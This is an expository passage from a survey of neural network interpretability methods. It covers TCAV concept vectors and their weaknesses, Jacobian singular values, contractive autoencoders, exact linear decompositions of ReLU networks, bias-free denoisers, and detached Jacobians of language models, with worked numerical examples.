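Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concept "striped" was important for zebras, and "red" was important for fire engines. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but it failed the significance test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always ranked highest. The method also linked "female" to the class "apron", although gender was not among the networks' labels.

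These results are plausible, but nobody knew in advance what the networks relied on. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. When 50 people used saliency maps to answer the same question, they were right 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

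The medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher level also had a fairly high score. This fits the network's tendency to grade level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted the network to give this sign less weight at level 1.

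### Whether the network uses the direction

The main objection to concept vectors is that a classifier can find a direction that separates two sets of images even if the rest of the network ignores that direction. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a layer encodes a concept from whether the network uses it. The classifier's accuracy shows the first, and the directional derivative is meant to show the second. In principle, the derivative answers the objection. For example, if the gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the concept vector is $(0, 1)$, the derivative is 0 even if the classifier is perfectly accurate.

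This works only if the vector points in the concept's true direction, and a classifier trained to separate examples won't necessarily find exactly that direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the class score has a gradient of $(1, -1)$ and the concept moves the activations along $(1, 1)$. The two are at right angles, so the concept has no effect on the score. But the classifier gives less weight to units with more variation unrelated to the concept. If the activations have twice as much of this variance along the second unit as along the first, the best separating vector is proportional to $(1, 0.5)$, and its dot product with the gradient is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The derivative is then positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 even though the concept has no effect.

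Pahde and colleagues recommend using the difference between the average activations of the two sets, which in this example is proportional to $(1, 1)$ and gives a derivative of 0. They tested this on artificial pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the beak, defined each class and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. The TCAV scores showed the greatest possible dependence on that part in all three networks tested when the difference of averages was used, but in only one when classifiers were used. The classifiers were still better at telling whether a concept was present.

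A curved boundary between the two sets is a separate problem. Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the linear classifier with any differentiable function $c(z)$ that predicts the concept, and measure

$$\frac{\nabla g(z) \cdot \nabla c(z)}{\|\nabla c(z)\|^2}$$

If $c$ is linear, this is the TCAV derivative divided by the length of the classifier's weight vector.

#### Concepts that occur together

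Neither remedy solves the problem of correlated concepts. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones when 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar left its prediction unchanged, so the network had learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score for colour was still 1.0.

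In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found a similar error with artificial images in which only triangles could be red. "Red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", even though the network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly and so probably didn't rely on colour. The vector for "red" partly pointed towards "triangle". Taking the difference of averages probably wouldn't help, because every image containing red also contains a triangle.

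The most direct way to test whether a concept affects the output is to change only that concept in the image, as Goyal and colleagues did with the bars. This is much harder to do with photographs.

#### The sign without the size

Schrouff and colleagues explain that TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative because the derivatives have no natural scale. In the zebra example, the score of 0.75 suggests that stripes favour "zebra", but the average derivative is $-0.2$ because the single negative value is large in magnitude.

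Discarding the size of the derivatives also makes weak effects look important. Schrouff and colleagues repeated the test with bars whose colour was unrelated to their orientation. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. Been Kim, TCAV's lead author, co-wrote both studies of coloured bars.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that adding random images often reduced the score's variance at first, but that the variance then levelled off. They suspected borderline inputs, for which a tiny change in the vector can reverse the derivative's sign. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with an average of $\Phi(\alpha S_C(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it rises. A derivative of 0 then counts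 as one half. This steadies the borderline cases, but each image still counts for between 0 and 1, so the large negative derivative in the zebra example has little influence, and the example scores 0.66 with $\alpha = 1$.

Even when its size is used, a derivative describes only small changes. For the fourth zebra photograph, it predicts that moving the activations back by 5 along $v_C$, from $(4, 4)$ to $(1, 0)$, would raise the score by $5 \times 4.4 = 22$. The score rises only from 1 to 2. Schrouff and colleagues therefore combined concept vectors with integrated gradients. For one choice of baseline, their measure is exactly the change in output from such a move. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), Pfau, Young and colleagues also measure a concept's effect by moving the activations.

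#### The choice of images and layer

The meaning of a concept vector depends on the images the researcher collects. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different image collections led to very different explanations of the same model, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain.

A concept vector also depends on which images without the concept are used to train it. Nicolson and colleagues trained concept vectors for a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as the contrast, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. Using skin images that lacked the concept raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the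 one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because both had the same contrast images.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet many of the scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. Agreement with medical knowledge, as in the retinopathy experiment, is therefore weak evidence that a concept vector is valid.

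A concept's measured effect can also depend on the layer. In an ImageNet network, "striped" had a positive effect on the "tiger" prediction at a late layer but no significant effect at earlier ones, although at every layer tested, a classifier could detect stripes from that layer's activations with over 96 percent accuracy.

### Attribution from one hidden layer to another

Researchers can also study channels without choosing concepts in advance. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used activation maximisation to make a picture of what each channel of GoogLeNet detects. They then estimated each channel's contribution to a class using gradient times activation. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user could see that the network had detected floppy ears and how much this supported that label.

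The same calculation works between two hidden layers. If $z_i$ is an activation in the lower layer and $u_j$ is one in the higher layer, the contribution of $z_i$ to $u_j$ is approximately

$$A_{ij} = z_i\,\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial z_i}$$

These are the entries of the Jacobian between the two layers, each multiplied by the corresponding lower-layer activation. A user can select a channel and see which lower channels contributed most to it and which higher channels it supports. The pictures make this useful, since a list of numbered channels would mean little.

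A layer can have tens of thousands of units and hundreds of channels, so Olah and colleagues used matrix factorisation to combine units that were active together into a few groups. A group's contribution is the dot product of its activations with the gradient. Finding the groups doesn't require labelled examples, as concept vectors do, but it has to be repeated for each image. Adding up contributions over positions or channels also discards information. For example, the total for "floppy ear" doesn't show where in the photograph the network detected the ears.

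GoogLeNet's pooling layers make the true gradient noisy, so for their heatmaps Olah and colleagues divided the gradient among all the activations in each pooled region, in proportion to each activation's size. The resulting heatmaps are cleaner but, as with guided backpropagation, no longer show the network's actual derivatives.

Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative and doubted that any existing attribution method was quite right. Some units responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so a single picture could misrepresent them. They were more concerned that when activations interact, the credit each one receives can depend on the path along which a method changes them. For example, integrated gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method can divide the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ differently.

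They considered attribution between adjacent layers reliable because the mapping is essentially linear. In the small network at $(4, 1)$, for example, the inputs contribute 4 and 1 to $h_2$, and the bias of $-4$ brings its value to 1. For layers further apart, their only evidence was their experience that attributions from high-level features to the output were much more consistent than attributions to the input. The article reports no measurements of how accurate the linear approximation is across several layers.

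## Which changes a layer keeps and which it discards: singular values of the Jacobian

The researcher chooses the direction of a concept vector, but the input-to-hidden Jacobian itself determines which input directions change the hidden layer most and which barely change it. Finding these directions requires analyzing the Jacobian as a whole matrix rather than row by row.

A small input change $\delta$ changes the hidden layer by about $J\delta$. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix $J$ as

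$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the hidden layer's space. A small step along $v_i$ moves the hidden layer $\sigma_i$ times as far along $u_i$, where the singular value $\sigma_i$ is zero or positive. The layer amplifies the change if $\sigma_i$ is large and discards it if $\sigma_i$ is zero.

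A Jacobian with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ has singular values 3, for the input direction $(1, 0)$, and 0.1, for $(0, 1)$. A step of 0.01 in the first input moves the hidden layer by 0.03, while the same step in the second moves it by 0.001. The layer turns the mixed direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(1.8, 0.08)$, so the larger component shrinks to a tenth of its size.

Singular vectors usually mix several inputs. In the small network at $(2, 1)$, the Jacobian has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and its singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 0. The layer amplifies changes along $(1, -1)$ and discards changes along $(1, 1)$, so raising both inputs slightly by the same amount does not change its output.

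### Contractive autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder computes the hidden layer $h(x)$, and a decoder turns it back into a reconstruction $r(x)$. With more hidden units than inputs, the network could copy its input without learning anything useful, so its training needs a further constraint. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, penalised the encoder's Jacobian. They minimised

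$$\sum_x \Big( L\big(x, r(x)\big) + \lambda\,\|J_h(x)\|_F^2 \Big), \qquad \|J_h\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. For the two-by-two example it is $9 + 0.01 = 9.01$.

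In a layer of sigmoid units, row $i$ of the Jacobian is the unit's weights times its slope, $h_i(1 - h_i)$. The penalty is therefore

$$\|J_h(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1 - h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2$$

which takes about as much work to compute as the reconstruction error. A unit with weights $(3, 4)$ adds $0.25^2 \times 25 = 1.56$ to the penalty when its activation is 0.5, but only about 0.002 when its activation is 0.99. Training can thus lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by saturating the units. Saturation, which misleads attribution methods, is here a way to make the layer ignore changes. If the encoder is linear, only the first way is open, and the penalty is the same as weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared weights.

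On its own, the penalty would make the hidden layer constant. The reconstruction error prevents this because the decoder needs different hidden values to reconstruct similar training examples accurately. If the training set contains the same digit in slightly different positions, the hidden layer must change when the digit shifts slightly. But real digits don't differ by random specks, so making the layer insensitive to specks lowers the penalty and barely affects reconstruction. Only the directions in which the data vary should keep large singular values. Rifai and colleagues also made the decoder use the encoder's weights, since otherwise the encoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the hidden values and the decoder could scale them back up.

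They trained several kinds of autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST digits, measured the average norm of the Jacobian, and then trained each network further as a classifier:

| Autoencoder | Test error (%) | Jacobian norm (× 10⁻⁴) | Saturated units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14 | 0.73 | 86 |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18 | 0.86 | 18 |
| Denoising, deleted pixels | 1.57 | 7.87 | 68 |
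| Weight decay | 1.68 | 5.00 | 13 |
| Plain | 1.78 | 17.5 | 50 |

Rifai and colleagues concluded that the norm correlates strongly with the error, but the correlation is imperfect. On small greyscale photographs, the two denoising autoencoders had almost equal norms but error rates of 49.0 and 54.8 percent.

The singular values on those photographs supported the argument about directions. The contractive autoencoder had the fewest large ones, followed by the denoising autoencoder. The plain and weight-decay versions did not have their singular values concentrated in a few large ones. The contractive layer was less sensitive near real examples than further away, so it had not shrunk everything by the same factor.

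Denoising has a similar effect because it penalises a related Jacobian. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, showed that training with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ adds roughly $s^2\|J_r(x)\|_F^2$ to a squared reconstruction error, once that error is small. Because $J_r$ is the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, changes to the decoder can provide part of the reduction in this penalty. According to *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), many other autoencoders tend to contract near their training points without any explicit penalty on the Jacobian.

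### Singular vectors as tangents of the data

Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images. A common hypothesis is that they lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface called a manifold. If so, the leading singular vectors at a training example should be tangents, the directions in which a short step stays on the surface.

Later in 2011, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, computed these vectors for every training example. They used a version of the contractive autoencoder that also penalises differences between the Jacobians at nearby points. Displayed as images, the vectors for digits looked mostly like small shifts and rotations. For colour photographs they looked like changes to parts of objects, and for news stories they added or removed groups of related words. (Researchers have since examined singular vectors in denoising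 networks and, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), decoded those of language models into words.)

A slightly rotated 4 is still a 4, so a classifier's output should not change along the tangents. Rifai and colleagues added this penalty to the classifier's training error:

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{u \in B_x} \left\| \frac{\partial o}{\partial x}\, u \right\|^2$$

where $o$ is the output and $B_x$ is the set of tangents at $x$. The encoder is thus most sensitive to these directions, while the finished classifier learns to ignore them.

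The fairest comparison is with the same pretrained network without the tangent penalty. These are error rates on MNIST, in percent, with different numbers of labelled examples:

| Labelled examples | Ordinary network | Contractive pretraining | With tangent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81 | 13.47 | 12.03 |
| 600 | 11.44 | 6.3 | 5.13 |
| 1,000 | 10.7 | 4.77 | 3.64 |
| 3,000 | 6.04 | 3.22 | 2.57 |
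| Full training set | 1.60 | 1.04 | 0.81 |

The full-set result used a network with two hidden layers and 15 tangents per example. Its error rate was 0.81 percent, compared with 0.95 percent for a basic convolutional network, even though the convolutional network has knowledge about images built into its structure.

The tangents also helped a much simpler program that labels each image by its nearest training example. Letting images move along their tangents before measuring the distance raised accuracy from 86.9 to 88.7 percent on digits, but only from 25.4 to 26.5 percent on colour photographs. These results suggest that the singular vectors carry information about how digits vary. A control that penalised sensitivity along random directions would make the evidence stronger, since making a classifier less sensitive can help whatever the directions are.

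### Stacking gradients from many inputs

A decomposition at one input can't show how much the Jacobian changes from input to input. *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix* (Wang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016) studied this by taking the gradient of a single output at each of $n$ inputs and stacking the gradients as rows. The resulting matrix has $n$ rows and one column per input dimension regardless of the network's structure, so it can be used to compare very different networks. It describes the network's mapping from input to output, not a hidden layer.

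In the small network, the gradient is $(3, -3)$ at both $(2, 1)$ and $(2.5, 1)$. Stacking these two gradients as rows gives a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, because the network applies the same linear function at both points. At $(4, 1)$ the network applies a different linear function, and the gradient is $(1, -5)$. Stacking this gradient with $(3, -3)$ gives two nonzero singular values, about 6.4 and 1.9.

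Wang and colleagues divided the singular values by the largest one and added up the top 10 percent. They interpreted this score as the complexity of the function that a network had learned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found:

| Network | Score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 5.99 | 53.94 |
| 2 hidden layers | 13.94 | 54.23 |
| 3 hidden layers | 16.58 | 56.06 |
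| 4 hidden layers | 21.40 | 56.34 |
| Convolutional | 59.65 | 73.77 |
| Average of the 2-, 3- and 4-layer networks | 8.75 | 57.60 |

The first four networks had the same total number of hidden units, so the score rose with depth and not just with size. Training a shallow network on the outputs of a better one also raised its score, from 33.7 to 73.6, and its accuracy, from 62.3 to 73.6 percent.

The last row of the table is an exception to the link between score and accuracy. The average of the three networks was more accurate than any one of them but scored lower than the simplest of the three. Wang and colleagues took this as support for their interpretation, because averaging removes the parts where the networks differ and leaves a simpler function.

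Reviewers for ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that a purely linear network has only one nonzero singular value. Dividing by the largest value therefore gives all linear networks the same score, regardless of performance. One reviewer also found it odd that dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, raised the score, since it should restrict what a network can learn.

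A network can have a high score here even if its Jacobian has only a few large singular values at each input, as the contractive autoencoder's does. This can happen when the directions the network is sensitive to differ from one input to the next.

### Changes that people can see

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) asked whether people also fail to notice the changes that a layer discards. They modeled human vision as a layer's activations plus random noise. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every unit, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well an ideal observer could detect a small change, is $J^\top J$. Its eigenvectors are the singular vectors $v_i$, with eigenvalues $\sigma_i^2$.

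The smallest visible change along $v_i$ should then be proportional to $1/\sigma_i$. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1, a change in the second input would have to be 30 times as large as a change in the first to be equally visible.

For a photograph, the full matrix is too large to store, so Berardino and colleagues started from random noise, multiplied it by $J^\top J$ without building the matrix, rescaled the result, and repeated this until it settled on the direction with the largest eigenvalue. To find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from each diagonal entry and repeated the process. In the example, the diagonal $(9, 0.01)$ becomes $(0, -8.99)$, so repeated multiplication leaves only the second direction.

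They made each model's most and least noticeable distortions for six photographs. In each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the distortion strength at which people chose correctly 75 percent of the time. The larger the ratio between a model's two thresholds, the better the model matches human vision.

In a test with ten observers, early layers of VGG16 matched human perception better than deep layers did. People generally found the distortions that deep layers should have missed easier to see than those that early layers should have missed, so the deep layers discard changes that human vision keeps.

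Berardino and colleagues then compared models trained on human ratings of distorted images. A convolutional network with 436,908 parameters predicted held-out ratings with a correlation of 0.86, slightly better than the 0.82 of a 12-parameter model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. But the small model did much better in the threshold test, which had 19 observers. The gap was also large in an earlier experiment on one person, reported in Berardino, Laparra and colleagues (2017), *Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models*. The typical ratio between thresholds there was about 380 for the small model, and about 13 and 5 for two convolutional networks.

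The threshold test is demanding because it uses each model's most extreme predictions, but it does not test any of the directions in between. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, note that the threshold test can't separate two models with similar extremes. They instead search for the pair of distortions whose relative visibility varies most across a set of models.

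### Dependence on units and on the input

Singular values depend on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose the second input in the two-by-two example is a length in centimetres. If we record it in metres and adjust the weights to match, the network computes the same function, but the derivative of 0.1 becomes 10. The singular values are now 10 and 3, and the direction the layer almost discarded is now the one it amplifies most. Pixels share a unit, so the problem is less serious for images than for tables that mix lengths, ages and prices.

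The singular values also depend on the scale of the hidden units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it multiplies the unit's row of the layer's Jacobian by 100. A large singular value therefore doesn't show that the rest of the network depends on the corresponding direction.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses a method from control theory to combine the Jacobians on either side of a hidden layer. Let $B$ be the Jacobian of the hidden units with respect to the input, and $C$ the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden units. The matrix $BB^\top$ measures how easily the input can move each unit, and $C^\top C$ measures how strongly each unit moves the output. The square roots of the eigenvalues of their product, called Hankel singular values, rank directions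 in the hidden layer by both properties.

The nonzero Hankel values equal the singular values of $CB$, the Jacobian of the whole network, so rescaling the hidden units doesn't affect them. Moon's importance score for single units is less convincing. In the example with one input, the eigenvector is always proportional to $B$, so the score ranks units only by how far the input moves them.

A list of discarded directions also holds only near the input where the Jacobian was computed. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian are clearly above zero, although the input has 3,072 dimensions. The layer may still respond to the other directions at a different input. For example, the small network discards changes along $(1, 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, but at $(4, 1)$ both hidden units are on and both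 singular values are $\sqrt{2}$, so the layer discards nothing.

Moon shows the same dependence in a network with two inputs and six hidden units. At the input $(0.3, -0.2)$, the squared sensitivities of the three first-layer units are 0.470, 0.136 and 0.092. At $(-2, -2)$, where the units are closer to saturation, Moon gives 0.110, 0.030 and 0.018, but the printed weights yield 0.002, 0.001 and 0.016. With the corrected figures, the unit that is least sensitive at the first input is the most sensitive at the second.

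## Networks whose Jacobian reproduces the computation exactly

In a ReLU network, the Jacobian changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$f(x) = J(x)\,x + b(x)$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the whole network and $b(x)$ is the total effect of the biases. Inputs that turn on the same units form a region, and both $J$ and $b$ are constant within it. The small network has four regions:

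| Units on | Region | $J$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_1$ | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$ | (3, −3) | 0 |
| $h_2$ | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 4$ | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| Both | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 4$ | (1, −5) | 8 |

At $(4, 1)$ the formula gives $4 - 5 + 8 = 7$, the network's output. The point $(5, 2)$ is in the same region, so the same formula gives the output there, $5 - 10 + 8 = 3$. Computing the output from the hidden units also gives $3 \times 3 - 2 \times 3 = 3$.

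Without biases, $b(x)$ is zero and $f(x) = J(x)x$ holds exactly. If the bias of $h_2$ is 0 instead of $-4$, the hidden activations at $(4, 1)$ are 3 and 5, so the output is $9 - 10 = -1$. The Jacobian is still $(1, -5)$, and multiplying it by the input also gives $4 - 5 = -1$.

Regions can be very small. Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, because each layer can fold the input space, mapping several parts of it to the same outputs. For example, the two-unit layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1/2$, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Ten of these layers in a row have 20 hidden units and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,024 pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and $-1,024$. A single hidden layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces.

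### Extracting the local classifiers

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned a trained classifier into an equivalent set of linear classifiers. Their program, OpenBox, records which units are on for an input and multiplies the layers' weights together, leaving out the units that are off. This gives the matrix and the constant that produce the class scores for every input that turns on the same units.

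Each row of the matrix is the gradient of one class score, which researchers could already compute. OpenBox also finds where the region ends. Within a region, every hidden unit's pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so a linear inequality determines whether the unit stays on or off. For $(4, 1)$ in the small network, the inequalities are $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 4$.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks with ten hidden units that distinguished two kinds of clothing in 28-by-28-pixel images. Ten units allow 1,024 on-off patterns. The 8,000 training images produced only 78 of them when the network separated ankle boots from bags, and 23 when it separated coats from pullovers. Another network, with 22 hidden units and two inputs, used 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns.

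In a comparison with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's predictions on altered copies of an input, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's were far off for coats and pullovers. For about half of the images, the weights OpenBox gave pointed in exactly the same direction as those for the image's nearest neighbour, mostly because both images were in the same region. For the other half, even a network with ten hidden units applied different weights to the two similar images.

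### What the biases contribute

Gradient times input leaves out the biases, so it falls 8 short of the small network's output at $(4, 1)$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that, in general, a heatmap with one value per input can't both stay the same throughout a region and contain enough information to recover the output. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant term, which is one more number than the heatmap can hold. The gradient stays the same throughout a region but omits the constant term, while integrated gradients accounts for the output but varies within the region.

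A continuous version of their example is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

(The function in the paper jumps between regions, which a ReLU network can't do.) When both inputs are above 1, the function here simplifies to $3x_1 + x_2$, so the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients attributes 10 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$ at $(4, 4)$, but 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, which reverses the ranking.

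Srinivas and Fleuret call this counterintuitive, but it is a fault only if the attributions are supposed to measure sensitivity. The function is the sum of a term in $x_1$ and a term in $x_2$, which equal 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, so integrated gradients gives the correct contributions.

Their solution, the full-gradient representation, keeps a separate term for every bias $b_k$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

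In the small network at $(4, 1)$, the term for the bias of $h_2$ is $-4 \times -2 = 8$, which is the missing amount. At $(2, 1)$, $h_2$ is off and its term is zero. The formula must also include the constants that batch normalisation adds, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the ordinary biases.

In a convolutional network, the same bias applies at every position of a feature map, so its terms form an image. Srinivas and Fleuret combined these images with gradient times input to make a heatmap called FullGrad. They took absolute values, rescaled the values in each image and enlarged the smaller images, so the heatmap no longer adds up to the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that FullGrad also leaves out the bias terms of fully connected layers.

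Full gradients need no baseline, but they can be unhelpful when a network is saturated. The earlier example $y = \min(1, h_1)$ is the same as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1)$. At $h_1 = 2$ the ReLU is off, so the method attributes the whole output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU. The attributions sum exactly to the output, but they don't show that setting $h_1$ to 0 would lower the output to 0.

### Image denoisers without biases

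Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed the biases from denoisers, which are networks that estimate a clean image from a noisy one. In ordinary denoisers, the bias term $b(x)$ was small at the noise levels used in training but grew sharply beyond them, and performance collapsed at the same time.

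Mohan and colleagues trained versions of four denoisers without any additive constants, including those in batch normalisation. These versions performed as well as the originals within the range of noise levels used in training and much better outside it. One, trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, still worked well at 90. They acknowledged that they could not fully explain why. The design remains in use, for instance in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026).

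#### Rows as filters

Removing the biases also means that multiplying the Jacobian by the noisy image gives the denoised image. Each row is a filter that computes one denoised pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. If a row has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on pixels with brightness 100, 110 and 90, and zeros elsewhere, the denoised pixel is $50 + 33 + 18 = 101$.

In the examples Mohan and colleagues showed, the weights in each row summed to one, so each pixel was a weighted average of its surroundings, though some weights were negative. The averages covered smooth areas and stopped at edges. With more noise, they spread over a larger area. The Wiener filter, a classical method from 1950, also averages more widely when there is more noise, but it doesn't adapt to the content of the image.

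#### The directions that survive

Mohan and colleagues also computed the singular values of the Jacobian for patches of 40 by 40 pixels, where it is a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix. With noise of standard deviation 50, most singular values were close to zero in all ten images they tested. The input and output vectors of the larger singular values were nearly the same, so the network was roughly projecting the noisy image onto a small set of directions. These directions looked like features of the clean image, while the discarded ones looked like noise.

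They measured the number of directions kept by the sum of squared singular values, $d = \sum_i s_i^2$. On average, $d$ was roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The directions kept at a high noise level lay more than 95 percent within those kept at a lower one. The clean image also lay almost entirely within the directions kept, so nearly all of the remaining error is noise that survives the projection:

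$$\text{squared error} \approx \sigma^2 d \approx \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\sigma} = \alpha\sigma$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Doubling the noise level should therefore double the squared error, whereas with a fixed set of directions it would quadruple. The measured performance matched this prediction. The derivation treats the Jacobian as fixed while the noise varies, which is only approximately true. Even so, the match is good evidence for this reading of the Jacobian, because measuring the error doesn't involve the Jacobian at all.

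### The detached Jacobian of a language model

The linear layers in many large language models have no biases either. But these models also contain smooth gates, normalisation and attention, so multiplying their Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended the denoiser analysis by writing each of these operations as $A(x)\,x$, a factor that depends on the input times the input itself. The program holds $A(x)$ at its computed value while it differentiates, which it does in three places:

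| Operation | What the program freezes | What stays variable |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The measure of the vector's size that it divides by | The vector |
| Gated activation | The gate | The values that the gate multiplies |
| Attention | The weights that set how much each token reads from the others | The information it reads |

Circuit analysis of transformers had already frozen attention weights in this way. The result is a "detached" Jacobian with one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token:

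$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $y$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Freezing changes only the derivatives, so the model's output stays the same.

A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports relative errors below $10^{-13}$ in double precision on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The earlier version reported about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision, so the remaining error is rounding. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output.

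For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden translated the leading singular vectors of the detached Jacobian into words. The output vectors gave plausible next words, such as "most" and "first". The input vectors gave words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection to it.

#### Why it is not the true derivative

In a ReLU network, freezing the on-off pattern doesn't affect the derivative, because a small change in the input doesn't change the pattern. In a language model, the frozen factors do respond to small changes, and the detached Jacobian leaves out this response. The difference can be large in normalisation. Making a vector 10 percent longer doesn't change its normalised version, apart from a tiny effect of a constant added for numerical stability, but the frozen calculation predicts that the result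 will also grow by 10 percent.

A gated unit shows the same problem. Let $y = \mathrm{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$, where $\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. At $(2, 1)$ the output is 1.76. There are two ways to freeze this unit, and both reproduce the output:

| | Entry for $x_1$ | Entry for $x_2$ | Entries times input | Predicted change if $x_1$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $\mathrm{Swish}(x_1)$, as Golden does | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0 |
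| Freeze $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1)$ and $x_2$ | 0.88 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.088 |
| True derivative | 1.09 | 1.76 | 3.94 | 0.109 |

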